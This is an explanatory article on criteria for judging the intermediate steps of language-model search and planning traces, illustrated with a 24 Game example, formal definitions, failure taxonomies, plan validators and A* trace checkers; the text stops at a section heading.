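# Judging the intermediate steps of language model search and planning by validity, effectiveness and necessity

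## Steps, states and traces: what is being judged

Validity, effectiveness and necessity are criteria for judging the intermediate steps a language model writes while it searches for or plans a solution. The whole written sequence of steps, including failed attempts, is called a trace. A step is valid if the rules of the problem permit it or if it follows from what came before. A step is effective if it brings the model closer to the goal or makes reaching it more likely. A step is necessary if removing it would break the trace or lose something the trace had achieved. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) name the three together as the properties of a systematic search. Most other researchers measure one or two of them, often under different names.

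### How a language model writes out a search

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. A model usually does better on a question that takes several operations if it writes them down before the answer. This written working is called a chain of thought. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a series of thoughts z₁, …, zₙ between a question x and an answer y. The model samples each thought given x and the thoughts before it, then samples y given x and all the thoughts. This description does not specify whether a thought is a phrase, a sentence or a paragraph.

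Search needs written intermediate steps more than most tasks do, because the next move and the stopping point both depend on what the search has found so far. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, point out that a transformer, the usual design for a language model, performs a fixed depth of computation in each pass through the network. It therefore cannot be expected to complete a search of arbitrary length in one pass. Intermediate text lets it record a partial result and continue from it.

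A plain chain of thought doesn't backtrack, though, so an early mistake can make the whole chain fail. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4, a leading model of the time, on a hundred fairly hard rounds of the 24 Game, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 solved 7.3% when it answered directly and 4.0% with a chain of thought. About 60% of the chains had failed after their first step.

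To fix this, they put an outside program in charge of the search. The program stores partial solutions in a tree and controls the order in which they are explored. At each point in the tree, it prompts the model to propose possible next steps, then prompts it again to rate whether each result can reach 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It keeps the five best candidates and goes one level deeper. GPT-4 solved 74% of the games this way.

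The whole search can also be written as a single text, without the program. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote searches as strings that record the current state, the operation tried, the check against the target and each return to an earlier state. They used problems from Countdown, a version of the 24 Game in which the target varies. They trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 such strings, only about 57% of which reached a solution. It solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the same kind of model trained only on the best solutions, without the failed attempts.

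Reasoning models, which developers train to work at length before they answer, produce similar searches in ordinary prose. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as deriving intermediate results, verifying them, backtracking and trying alternatives. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the long reasoning trace from the short final response that follows it, and the user may see little of the trace.

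### A small search in the 24 Game

The 24 Game is a convenient example because each part of a search is easy to identify in it. A state is what has been established so far, which in *Everything of Thoughts* (2023) is the set of numbers still available. An action replaces two of those numbers with the result of applying an operator to them. The initial state is the four numbers dealt, and the goal is to have only 24 left. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) counts 1,152 possible search paths for four numbers, so a computer can check them all.

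Yao and colleagues use the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 as an example. The trace below is their solution with an invented detour added.

1. 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4, 10.
2. 4 + 4 = 8, leaving 8, 10.
3. No combination of 8 and 10 gives 24.
4. Back to 4, 4, 10.
5. 4 + 4 = 8 again.
6. Back, then 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4, 6.
7. 4 × 6 = 24.

A dead end is a non-goal state from which no unexplored state can be reached in one move. The state 8, 10 becomes a dead end at step 3, once the trace has covered every result those two numbers can make (18, 2, −2, 80, 0.8 and 1.25). It was already hopeless when step 2 produced it. The state 4, 4, 10 is viable, meaning that a correct solution can still be reached from it, but only through the move made at step 6.

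The plan is the sequence of actions offered as the solution, without the search that found it. Here it is 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24, or (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) in one line. Gandhi and colleagues make the same distinction between the search trajectory and the correct path inside it. The distinction matters for judging because 4 + 4 = 8 is a legal step to try even though it is not in the plan. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) included this distinction in their marking rules in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. If a model tests an approach, finds it inadequate and drops it, that counts as exploration, but a false claim made along the way counts as an error.

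A variant of the trace has such an error in step 1, which reads "13 − 9 = 5". Everything else is unchanged, including the words "leaving 4, 4, 10". The false equation contradicts these numbers, but the later steps use the numbers, so the trace still arrives at 24.

### What the final answer hides

Anyone who marks only the last line gives both versions full credit. Yeadon and colleagues wanted to find out how often real traces resemble the variant. They collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, and labelled the answer and the first false step separately. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step.

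Most of those false steps did little harm. Eight were in an exploratory branch or were repaired before the conclusion, seven concerned side claims, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that did not affect the answer. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two cases. In one of them, the question asked, in part, whether one of a violin's resonance frequencies goes up or down when a player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but it based this on a decrease in amplitude, which is the wrong quantity.

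The rates are higher in other collections. In ProcessBench, where people marked the first wrong step in solutions to mathematics problems, 51.8% of the right-answer solutions to olympiad-level problems contain an error, according to the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025). *GRACE* (2026) instead measures how often flawed traces reach the right answer. When models reason over a text supplied to them, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still do so. In some of these traces the model relied on memorised knowledge that happened to agree with the answer key, and in others it corrected itself later. The matching figure for the physics solutions is 24 out of 107, or 22%. A rate from one of these settings can't be applied to another, because the models, the tasks and the definition of a bad step differ.

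A wrong answer can also follow sound steps. If step 7 of the running example read "4 × 6 = 26", the six steps before it would still be sound, but grading only the answer would give the trace the same score as one with no correct steps. *EngTrace* (2025) compares engineering solutions with the milestones of a reference derivation. For every model in that comparison, solutions with wrong answers contained far more of the milestones than would be expected by chance.

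### Where one step ends and the next begins

Scoring steps requires first deciding what counts as a step. *TRACES* (2026) finds that researchers have no consensus on this and use four methods. They split the text at tokens or sentences, split it at paragraph breaks, have the model emit a special marker between steps, or prompt a model to divide the text.

The most common way to split a trace into steps is at paragraph breaks, which in practice are blank lines. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends this choice by citing PRM800K, a large collection of human step labels with steps on separate lines, where the breaks often seem to match a move to a new subgoal. The paper also acknowledges that there are few direct tests of splitting methods.

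Splitting solutions into steps at blank lines has known faults. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observed in *StepWiser* that models often put a blank line before and after an equation, so the words announcing a calculation land in one step and the calculation in the next. They instead trained small models to mark off their own steps by purpose. For the smallest model, the average fell from 9.6 steps per solution to 6.0, while accuracy hardly changed (44.2% before, 44.7% after). A blank line can also fall in the middle of a derivation or a piece of code, so Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, split at a blank line only when it follows the end of a sentence. Zhang and colleagues start from blank lines and then redraw the boundaries using words that frequently open a step. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), a scorer may mark down a sound partial step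 merely because the text was cut at an awkward point.

How much the choice of unit matters depends on what one wants to count. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), switching from paragraphs to sentences raised the average from 111.7 units per trace to 182.3, but no reasoning type's share changed by more than about 6%. Rule-based segmentation can also come close to a language model's segmentation. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares the two on 545 traces and finds that 91.5% of the units matched and nearly all the rest were too coarse.

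Games and puzzles avoid this problem because their actions have natural boundaries. Yao and colleagues advise making a step small enough for a model to propose varied candidates and big enough for it to judge their prospects. In the 24 Game, such a step is one equation. Lu and colleagues instruct models to write in a fixed format that a simple program can read. Li and colleagues instead use a language model to parse ordinary prose, identifying each step's content and assigning it one of seven operations, such as deriving or verifying a result. Their parser agreed with reference labels at least 89% of the time on the 24 Game and two other tasks.

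The variant trace, which contains "13 − 9 = 5", shows how the cut affects a score. Suppose the model wrote one sentence for each numbered step and left only one blank line, after step 3. Suppose also that a parser keeps only the five explicit calculations, in steps 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7.

| Way of cutting | Units | Units with no false statement | Units that only repeat earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
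| Sentences | 7 | 6 (86%) | 1 (14%) |
| Blank lines | 2 | 1 (50%) | 0 (0%) |
| Parsed calculations | 5 | 4 (80%) | 1 (20%) |

The text is identical in all three rows. When it is split at blank lines, one false equation makes a whole paragraph invalid, and the repeated sum in step 5 is hidden because it falls in the same unit as the solution. A percentage of valid or redundant steps therefore means little without the rule used to split the text into steps.

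### The same questions under other names

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in the literature into four groups. The table tries each on the running example.

| Criterion in the survey | What it asks of a step | A step that fails | Nearest of the three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Is it true to the question and any material supplied? | A step that uses a 12, which nobody dealt | Validity |
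| Validity | Is it free of errors, given the steps before it? | 13 − 9 = 5 | Validity |
| Coherence | Do earlier steps supply what it needs? | 4 × 6 = 24, with step 6 deleted | Validity, in part |
| Utility | Does it contribute to the right answer? | 4 + 4 = 8 | Effectiveness |

Some researchers use the term factuality for what the survey calls groundedness, but factuality usually concerns facts from reliable sources and doesn't cover whether a step copies the numbers in the question correctly. Coherence fits least well. If step 6 is removed, the last line uses a 6 that no earlier step produced, though a reader can still work out that it comes from 10 − 4. Lee and Hockenmaier would call that line incoherent but valid, while under a strict reading of the game's rules it would be an illegal move because it takes two actions at once.

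The survey has no separate group for necessity. The closest concept is redundancy, which Lee and Hockenmaier connect with utility. But if utility means belonging to a correct solution, steps 2 and 5 fail in the same way. A separate criterion for necessity can distinguish step 2, which raises a possibility that the trace later rules out, from step 5, which only repeats the sum.

Terminology varies between papers, which can mislead readers who compare them. Zhang and colleagues use "micro-effectiveness" for steps that are locally valid and consistent, and classify redundancy under "efficiency". "Faithfulness" can mean consistency with the question and the earlier steps, or that the text reflects how the model actually arrived at its answer.

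The terms for measuring tools are used somewhat more consistently. A rollout is a continuation sampled from a partial trace to see how it ends. Xiong and colleagues sample 16 rollouts from each step and calculate the share that finish correctly. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a trace, not only the final answer. A judge is a language model prompted to assess another model's steps. None of these terms specifies which criterion a score reflects. For example, Lee and Hockenmaier note that some process reward models are trained on correctness labels and others on estimates of the chance of reaching the right answer.

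## A formal definition that joins the three criteria

In May 2025 Lu and colleagues combined validity, effectiveness and necessity in one definition of systematic search. The definition treats a search as a sequence of states, which makes the criteria exact enough for a program to check. It also has gaps, and the short 24 Game trace is enough to find them.

### Problems, traces and systematic exploration

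A problem has four parts, (S, T, s₀, G). S is the set of all possible states, s₀ is the initial state and G is the set of goal states. T(s′, s) is 1 if a solver can go from s′ to s in one move, and 0 otherwise. In the running example, T(s′, s) is 1 if one arithmetic operation on two numbers turns s′ into s.

A trace J is a finite sequence of states, and an exploration is a trace that begins at s₀. An exploration is systematic if it has three properties:

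- Validity: T is 1 for every pair of neighbouring states in J.
- Effectiveness: J contains at least one goal.
- Necessity: every state in J is necessary. To test a state, one deletes it from J, alone or together with any other states. The state is necessary if every such deletion makes the rest of the trace invalid or leaves it with fewer goals or dead ends.

Lu and colleagues include dead ends in the last property so that a search gets credit for ruling out alternatives as well as for finding a solution.

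### The 24 Game trace under the definition

Written as states, the running example looks like this:

4, 9, 10, 13 → 4, 4, 10 → 8, 10 → 4, 4, 10 → 8, 10 → 4, 4, 10 → 4, 6 → 24

Step 3 adds nothing to this list. Strictly, the solver would have to move to each of the six results of combining 8 and 10, and come back each time, before 8, 10 became a dead end. This list is shorter because it includes those checks in the first visit to 8, 10.

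The forward moves are all valid, but the moves back are not. For example, going from 8, 10 back to 4, 4, 10 turns two numbers into three, which no arithmetic operation does. T therefore needs an undo move, because the definition, read literally, excludes every trace that backtracks, including depth-first search, which is Lu and colleagues' own example of a systematic method.

Letting T run in both directions allows too much, because a solver could then "return" to states it never visited. From 8, 10, for instance, it could go to 3, 5, 10 or any other state that leads to 8, 10. The state 8, 10 would also always have an unvisited neighbour, so it could never count as a dead end. This can be fixed by including in each state the moves that produced it, so that it has only one predecessor. In Lu and colleagues' format for permutation puzzles, for example, a state is a partial list such as [1,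 3], an undo removes the last entry, and the model writes a BACKTRACK line for each return. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead separates the tree of steps from the order in which a model visits them, so going back is a jump between two nodes and doesn't have to be a move in the game.

The variant trace, in which step 1 reads "13 − 9 = 5, leaving 4, 4, 10", shows a different weakness. T compares states, so it can catch false arithmetic only if the parser takes those states from the equations. In this trace, the equation gives the state 4, 5, 10, and step 2 then adds two 4s when only one is available. If the parser instead takes the state from the words after "leaving", the move is legal and the trace is as valid as the original.

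The trace is effective because it contains 24. Effectiveness is a property of the whole trace, so it does not distinguish 4 + 4 = 8 from 10 − 4 = 6, although only one of them led towards the goal. That requires a separate measure of each step's progress, such as how much the step changes the chance of success. The criterion is also easy to satisfy, because a trace that reaches 24 and then reports that no solution exists is still effective.

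Whether a repeated step is necessary depends on how dead ends are counted. Deleting the second 8, 10 and the 4, 4, 10 that follows it leaves a valid trace that still reaches 24. If every visit to a dead end counts, the deletion reduces the count from two to one, so the repeat passes as necessary. Further returns to 8, 10 would pass too, however many the solver made. If only distinct states count, both traces have one dead end and the repeat is unnecessary, as it should be. But deleting the first visit instead of the second gives the same sequence, so the test also needs a rule that the earliest visit stays.

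The definition should also require the remaining trace to begin at s₀. Without that condition, even the direct solution fails, because one could delete its first three states and keep only 24, a one-state trace that breaks no rule and contains the goal.

### Whether a first visit to a dead end is necessary

The first visit to 8, 10 is necessary under either way of counting, because a trace without a visit to it has no dead end. A removal test on the finished plan alone would not cover that state.

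Exploring a hopeless branch is arguably necessary, because a solver can't identify it as hopeless beforehand. In some problems, ruling out branches is the entire task. For example, four 1s can't make 24, and a search can establish this only by ruling out every branch. The definition handles this case badly because such a search never reaches a goal, so it isn't effective and therefore can't be systematic, however thorough it is.

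The argument against the definition is that it does not penalize dead ends. Under it, a depth-first search that closes every losing branch before it reaches 24 is just as systematic as the three-move solution. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does penalize wrong branches. It gives models life-and-death problems from the board game Go, turns each model's reasoning into a tree of candidate moves, and scores the search from 0 to 100. Half of the score depends on how little effort the model puts into wrong branches, and the other half on how early it tries the right move. A first visit to a losing move lowers the score even if the model never repeats it.

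Another option is to count a dead end only if the model goes on to use it. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, turn reasoning about logic puzzles into a graph of claims and measure the share of claims that feed into the solution. An eliminated possibility counts if the model deduces part of the solution from it. In the 24 Game trace, 10 − 4 = 6 doesn't follow from the failure of 4 + 4, so the visit to 8, 10 would not count.

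These measures differ because finding one solution and covering every possibility are different tasks. A first visit to a dead end is necessary for complete coverage, but when the task is to find one solution, it adds a step without leading to a solution. Whether the solver could have avoided that step depends on the information it had beforehand.

### Why an incomplete search can look reliable

Lu and colleagues use a small model to show how a search fault can stay hidden. A solver does a depth-first search of a binary tree of depth d, where m of the leaves are solutions. At each decision point, the solver may overlook one of the two branches and everything below it. Let q be the chance that it keeps the branch leading to a given solution.

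The solver can reach that solution only if it keeps the right branch at every level, which has probability q^(d−1). It misses all m solutions with probability (1 − q^(d−1))^m. The chance of success is therefore

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 0.99, the results are:

| Depth d | Success with 1 solution | Success with 10 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
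| 500 | 0.007 | 0.06 |

With ten solutions, this solver fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 searches at depth 50 and in about 94% of searches at depth 500, though its fault is the same at both depths. The solver would score nearly perfectly on a benchmark of shallow problems with many solutions.

The formula assumes that omissions at different levels are independent and that the solver loses or keeps each solution independently of the others. But solutions that lie close together in a tree share most of their path. If all ten were close together in a tree of depth 200, a single omission higher up would remove them all, and success would be about 0.14 instead of 0.77. Lu and colleagues also set q to one minus the chance of overlooking either branch, which assumes that the overlooked branch is always the one needed to reach a solution. If both branches are equally likely to be overlooked, q = 0.99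 corresponds to an omission at one decision point in fifty.

A further assumption is a budget of more than d · 2^d moves. At depth 50 that is over 5 × 10^16, far more than any model can write. A practical solver at such depths has to skip branches on purpose, so the useful question is whether it skips the right ones.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes similar assumptions about long tasks in general, that accuracy is constant and independent at each step and that models don't correct themselves. In its experiments, however, models' step accuracy isn't constant over a long task, and models may correct their mistakes. The paper also draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same kind of mathematics, that a small gain in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. This is also true of Lu and colleagues' formula, in which raising q from 0.99 to 0.999 lifts the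 probability of success at depth 500, with ten solutions, from 0.06 to 0.9999.

### Three classes of failure

Lu and colleagues sort the failures they observed into three classes with eight types. The examples below are adapted to the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13.

| Class | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Boundary violation | Using the 10 twice |
| Invalid exploration | Procedure omission | Giving up after step 3 |
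| Invalid exploration | Incorrect backtracking | Going back from 8, 10 to 4, 10 |
| Unnecessary exploration | State revisitation | Trying 4 + 4 = 8 again at step 5 |
| Unnecessary exploration | Infinite self-loop | Repeating steps 4 and 5 until the tokens run out |
| Evaluation error | State staleness | Adding the 9 at step 2, after step 1 has used it up |
| Evaluation error | Execution error | 13 − 9 = 5 |
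| Evaluation error | Unfaithful conclusion | Reaching 24, then answering that no solution exists |

The self-loop occurs in practice. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, which make 24 as 8 × (2 + 13 − 12), one model repeated the same loop of attempts ninety times and used up its whole token budget.

These classes fit the definition only loosely. Giving up early counts as invalid exploration, but it breaks no rule in T, since every move the solver made may be legal. Evaluation errors don't correspond to any property, and no class covers effectiveness. Some types also overlap. In the 24 Game, Lu and colleagues treat using a number that has already been used as a boundary violation, but it looks just like reasoning from a stale state. They also mention abandoning a promising path midway, a failure they found hard to define or measure. Li and colleagues have since defined finer types that include it.

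### The eight tasks and the permutation experiment

The failures come from eight tasks: counting elements in a sequence, finding the maximum in a sliding window, counting islands on a grid, edit distance between two strings, hierarchical clustering, prime factorisation, listing permutations, and the 24 Game. Lu and colleagues chose tasks whose size they could control and whose steps a program could compare with a standard solution. The prompts forbid code and tools and set no limit on thinking, but the model must then write its trace in a fixed format inside answer tags. In the 24 Game, each line of this trace is an attempt that uses all four numbers, such as 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19, so the trace never shows a return to a partial state.

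Four of the tasks have standard methods that never backtrack, so errors on them are better evidence about bookkeeping than about search. In one counting task, a small model had to find every "h" in a string of 80 characters. It lost track of its position, described characters past the end of the string, and reported five instead of four. In a sliding-window task, another model treated a list of 30 numbers as having 29 and left out the last of the 26 windows.

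Lu and colleagues used the permutation task to measure how performance changes with size. The model gets a list that may contain duplicates and must write out every distinct ordering. The list [1, 3, 1] has three: [1, 1, 3], [1, 3, 1] and [3, 1, 1]. The solution coverage ratio is the fraction of correct orderings that the model reaches, so a trace that reaches two of these three scores 67%.

This ratio is stricter than the definition. A trace that goes straight to 1, 1, 3 and stops is valid, contains a goal and has no superfluous state, so it counts as systematic, but its coverage is only 33%. The experiment therefore tests for completeness, which none of the three properties requires.

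The six models were two small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 itself, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Coverage fell for all of them as the number of orderings grew, and it fell sooner for the smaller ones. In a position paper presented at a 2025 workshop, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that current models wander through a solution space and don't explore it systematically. The experiment is modest, since they ran the three smaller models ten times and the others once.

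Coverage may also fall because a model runs out of tokens. A complete trace gets longer with every extra ordering, and the three smaller models could write at most 32,768 tokens. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) objects to very large test problems in general for this reason, since it's hard to tell poor reasoning from too little room to write.

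Listing a set may also be difficult in itself. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models short word lists and a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. The models were much better at judging each word than at listing all the words that fit, and most of their errors were omissions. They understood the rules, since they could turn them into working code almost perfectly. These models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 reasoned first, the gap between its judging and listing scores shrank from 0.259 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Low coverage in an early model is therefore weak evidence about a newer one.

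### What has changed with later models

Newer models can solve harder problems before they break down. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles of adjustable difficulty, including Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, and accepted only fully valid solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Lu and colleagues' six models, typically broke down at levels 1 to 3, while GPT-5 Pro reached levels 5 or 6 on most tasks before breaking down. Similarly, when Arkoudas and Batzoglou had models write proofs that a program could check, o3's accuracy dropped sharply as the problems grew, while the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 declined gently.

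Accuracy still falls as problems get harder. On Berdoz and colleagues' 21 kinds of logic puzzle, GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the trivial instances, 58.1% of those at a normal human level and 5.7% of the hard ones. It wrote almost five times as many tokens on the hard instances as on the trivial ones. In Bai and colleagues' Go problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right first move in 80.0% of easy problems and 33.0% of hard ones when it could choose from four candidates. On hard problems with an open board, where it had to come up with candidates itself, it found the right move in 19.0%. Difficulty therefore accounts for most of the drop from 80.0% to 19.0%, but having to come up with candidates also matters. KataGo, a Go program that combines a neural network with explicit search, solved 43.0% of the hard problems on an open board.

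A steady error rate can make a model's success rate collapse abruptly as puzzles get larger. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so a solver that gets each move right 99% of the time would finish about 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven and 0.6% with nine. Utsho and colleagues suggest that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching instead of a real algorithm, but this example shows that it is poor evidence that a model has switched to a different way of working.

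The newest models in these tests date from the first half of 2026. The tests count solved problems rather than the share of solutions found, so they don't measure how much solution coverage has improved.

### Whether the forced format causes some of the failures

Following a strict output format could take effort away from the search. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked models to answer in formats such as JSON, a common notation for structured data. Across six open-weight models, accuracy fell significantly in 72 of 144 comparisons and rose significantly in four. Most of the loss came from the request for a format rather than from software that forced the output to comply. Three recent closed models lost little or no accuracy from the request alone.

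Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much JSON lowers accuracy depends on how close a model is to its limit. On hard competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with it, largely because it ran out of tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, a difference of only seven problems out of 133. Lee and colleagues found Haiku 4.5 unharmed, but Fan used harder problems and a long list of required fields, which may explain the disagreement.

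Both studies found that models recover most of the lost accuracy if they reason freely first and format afterwards. Lu and colleagues' prompts allow this order, so the format probably harmed the search less than the objection implies. But with this order, the trace that the program checks may be an account written after the search. In the 24 Game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried many combinations but listed only a few when it had to report its attempts. In the permutation task, the same kind of omission would lower coverage even if the model had found every ordering while thinking.

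Giving models an explicit undo move can also change how they perform. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), the two strongest models lost accuracy when they had to solve spatial puzzles one move at a time, and lost more when they could also take moves back, though they rarely did so. Weaker models took moves back often, and some improved.

Researchers can avoid these effects by letting models write freely and reconstructing the search afterwards. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) does this for a two-player game and finds that models look fewer moves ahead than people do. Bai and colleagues also let models write in any format. Their extraction method agreed with human experts on 93–98% of a sample. However, some closed models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out branches. Models still did poorly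 on the harder problems Bai and colleagues set, so a forced format can't be the whole explanation for weak search.

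## Validity: whether a step is permitted or follows

Lu and colleagues' definition calls a trace valid if the rules of the problem allow every move in it. Other researchers also apply the word to steps that aren't moves, such as equations, deductions and stages of an algorithm. A step can therefore be valid in four senses:

- Permitted: the rules allow the move in the current state.
- Correctly computed: the result that the step gives is right.
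- Entailed: the statement must be true if the problem and the earlier steps are.
- True to a procedure: a named method, such as depth-first search, would take this step at this point.

### The four senses on the 24 Game trace

With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the step "12 + 12 = 24" is correctly computed but not permitted, because 12 is not one of the available numbers. The step "13 − 9 = 5" is a permitted subtraction with the wrong result. Step 3 of the running example, "No combination of 8 and 10 gives 24", is a conclusion rather than a move, so the relevant test is entailment, which it passes. It would not follow that 4, 4 and 10 can't make 24 either, because 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24.

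Step 5, which tries 4 + 4 = 8 again, is permitted, correctly computed and true. It fails only as a step of depth-first search, which doesn't return to a state it has finished exploring. Repeating the step is an error only if the task was to follow that method.

The verdict on some steps depends on how one applies each test:

| Step | Permitted | Correctly computed | Entailed | True to depth-first search |
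|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5 + 4 = 9, leaving 9, 10", after "13 − 9 = 5, leaving 4, 5, 10" | Only in the state as written | Yes | Only with the false step as a premise | Only in the state as written |
| "Suppose 8 and 10 make 24", before a refutation | Not a move | Nothing to compute | Not as a claim; an assumption needs no support | Not part of the method |
| "No combination of 8 and 10 gives 24", with no results listed | Not a move | No results to check | Yes | No, if the solver must try each combination |
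| "13 − 9 = 5, leaving 4, 4, 10" | Yes | No | The equation no, the new state yes | Yes, if the checker goes by the state |

The addition 5 + 4 = 9 is a correct deduction from the false step 13 − 9 = 5. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each step with the earlier steps it depends on, so that one mistake doesn't count against everything after it. This helps to locate an error, but a plan that contains the false step still isn't a solution. In standard logic, however, anything follows from a contradiction, so a checker that kept 13 − 9 = 5 as a premise alongside ordinary arithmetic would accept every later statement as entailed.

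A checker has to keep assumptions separate from claims to handle suppositions. *ProofGap* (2026), a benchmark of individual proof steps, has commands that move an assumption into the local context and record which assumptions a step uses. Without such a record, "Suppose 8 and 10 make 24" looks like a false claim, even though a proof that they can't make 24 needs it.

Step 3 is true and entailed, even though the trace never lists the six results that make it true. A reader needs those results written out to verify the step. The last row contains the error from the variant trace, which a checker misses if it checks only the numbers after "leaving".

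### How a plan validator works

Automated planning, a field much older than language models, has programs that test whether each action in a plan is permitted. These programs represent a state as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it adds or deletes.

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, used such descriptions to test language models. One of their two domains is Blocksworld, in which a single hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The prompt gives the rules in English, and the model writes one action per line. A validator such as VAL, a standard program for this purpose, can then check the plan as follows:

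1. A parser turns each line into a formal action, for example by taking the verb as the action and the nouns as its objects.
2. The validator tests whether the action's preconditions hold in the current state.
3. If they do, it deletes and adds the facts that the action changes, which gives the next state.
4. After the last action, it tests whether the goal holds.

Suppose a blue block is on an orange block, which is on the table. The blue block is clear (nothing is on top of it), and the hand is empty. The goal is to hold the orange block.

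| Action | Preconditions | Facts deleted | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack blue from orange | Blue is on orange; blue is clear; hand is empty | All three | Hand holds blue; orange is clear |
| Put down blue | Hand holds blue | Hand holds blue | Blue is on the table; blue is clear; hand is empty |
| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table; orange is clear; hand is empty | All three | Hand holds orange |

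Each action's preconditions hold when it is taken, and the final state contains the goal, so the plan is valid. Without the second action, the plan would fail at "Pick up orange" because the hand would still hold the blue block. If the goal were to have the orange block on top of the blue one, all three actions would still be permitted, but the plan would need one more action to reach the goal.

The move 13 − 9 = 4 fits the same form. Its preconditions are that 13 and 9 are available, and its effects are to delete both and add a 4. A state here is a set of facts, so the two 4s in 4, 4, 10 need separate names.

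A validator accepts a plan that works even if some of its actions are unnecessary. In one of PlanBench's sample problems, GPT-4 moved a red block unnecessarily and took six actions where four were enough, but the plan still counted as a success. In another PlanBench task, the model acts as the validator. It must say whether a plan succeeds and, if not, identify either the first impossible action and a missing precondition, or an unmet goal. GPT-4, now an old model, was right on 352 of 600 plans.

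Renaming the actions in a planning problem makes no difference to a validator, but it can change how often a model's plans are valid. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave one model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the names replaced by meaningless ones. The rules and the shortest solutions stayed the same. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the ordinary names to 40.0% with all of them replaced, because the model wrote more malformed and impermissible actions. With only 40 problems, the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result suggests that a model's rate of valid steps depends partly on how familiar the wording is.

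### Replaying an A* search

A plan validator checks only the solution, not the search that led to it. The search itself can be checked if it follows exact rules, as in A*, which finds a shortest path. A* keeps an open list of places it has found but not yet examined, and a closed list of places it has finished with. It repeatedly moves the place with the lowest f = g + h from the open list to the closed list and adds that place's neighbours to the open list. Here g is the cost of reaching the place from the start, and h is an estimate of the remaining cost.

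Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models to write out this process for mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each entry in a trace is the word "create" (put a cell on the open list) or "close" (move it to the closed list), followed by the cell's coordinates and its g and h values. Their checker reads the entries in order and applies each one to its own open and closed lists. The trace is valid if the checker closes the goal without finding a violation and the path it finds matches the model's plan.

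As an example, take a corridor of three cells, from the start at (1, 1) through (1, 2) to the goal at (1, 3), with a wall at (2, 2). A correct trace creates and closes the three cells in order. The checker distinguishes seven violations:

| Violation | Example in the corridor |
|---|---|
| Parsing error | An entry with only one coordinate |
| Wall exploration | Closing the wall cell (2, 2) |
| Invalid neighbour | Creating (1, 3) straight after closing (1, 1) |
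| Already closed | Closing (1, 1) a second time |
| Not in open list | Closing (1, 3) before creating it |
| Goal not reached | Stopping after closing (1, 2) |
| Trace and plan mismatch | Closing the goal, then giving a plan that takes a different route |

The repeated 4 + 4 = 8 in the 24 Game trace would count as "already closed" in a checker of this kind.

A single violation makes the whole trace invalid, but none of the seven violations covers a wrong cost or closing a cell that doesn't have the lowest f. As described, the checker would pass a trace that searches the maze legally but not in the order that A* requires. The models in these experiments sometimes reached correct plans through invalid traces.

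### Translating ordinary sentences into logic

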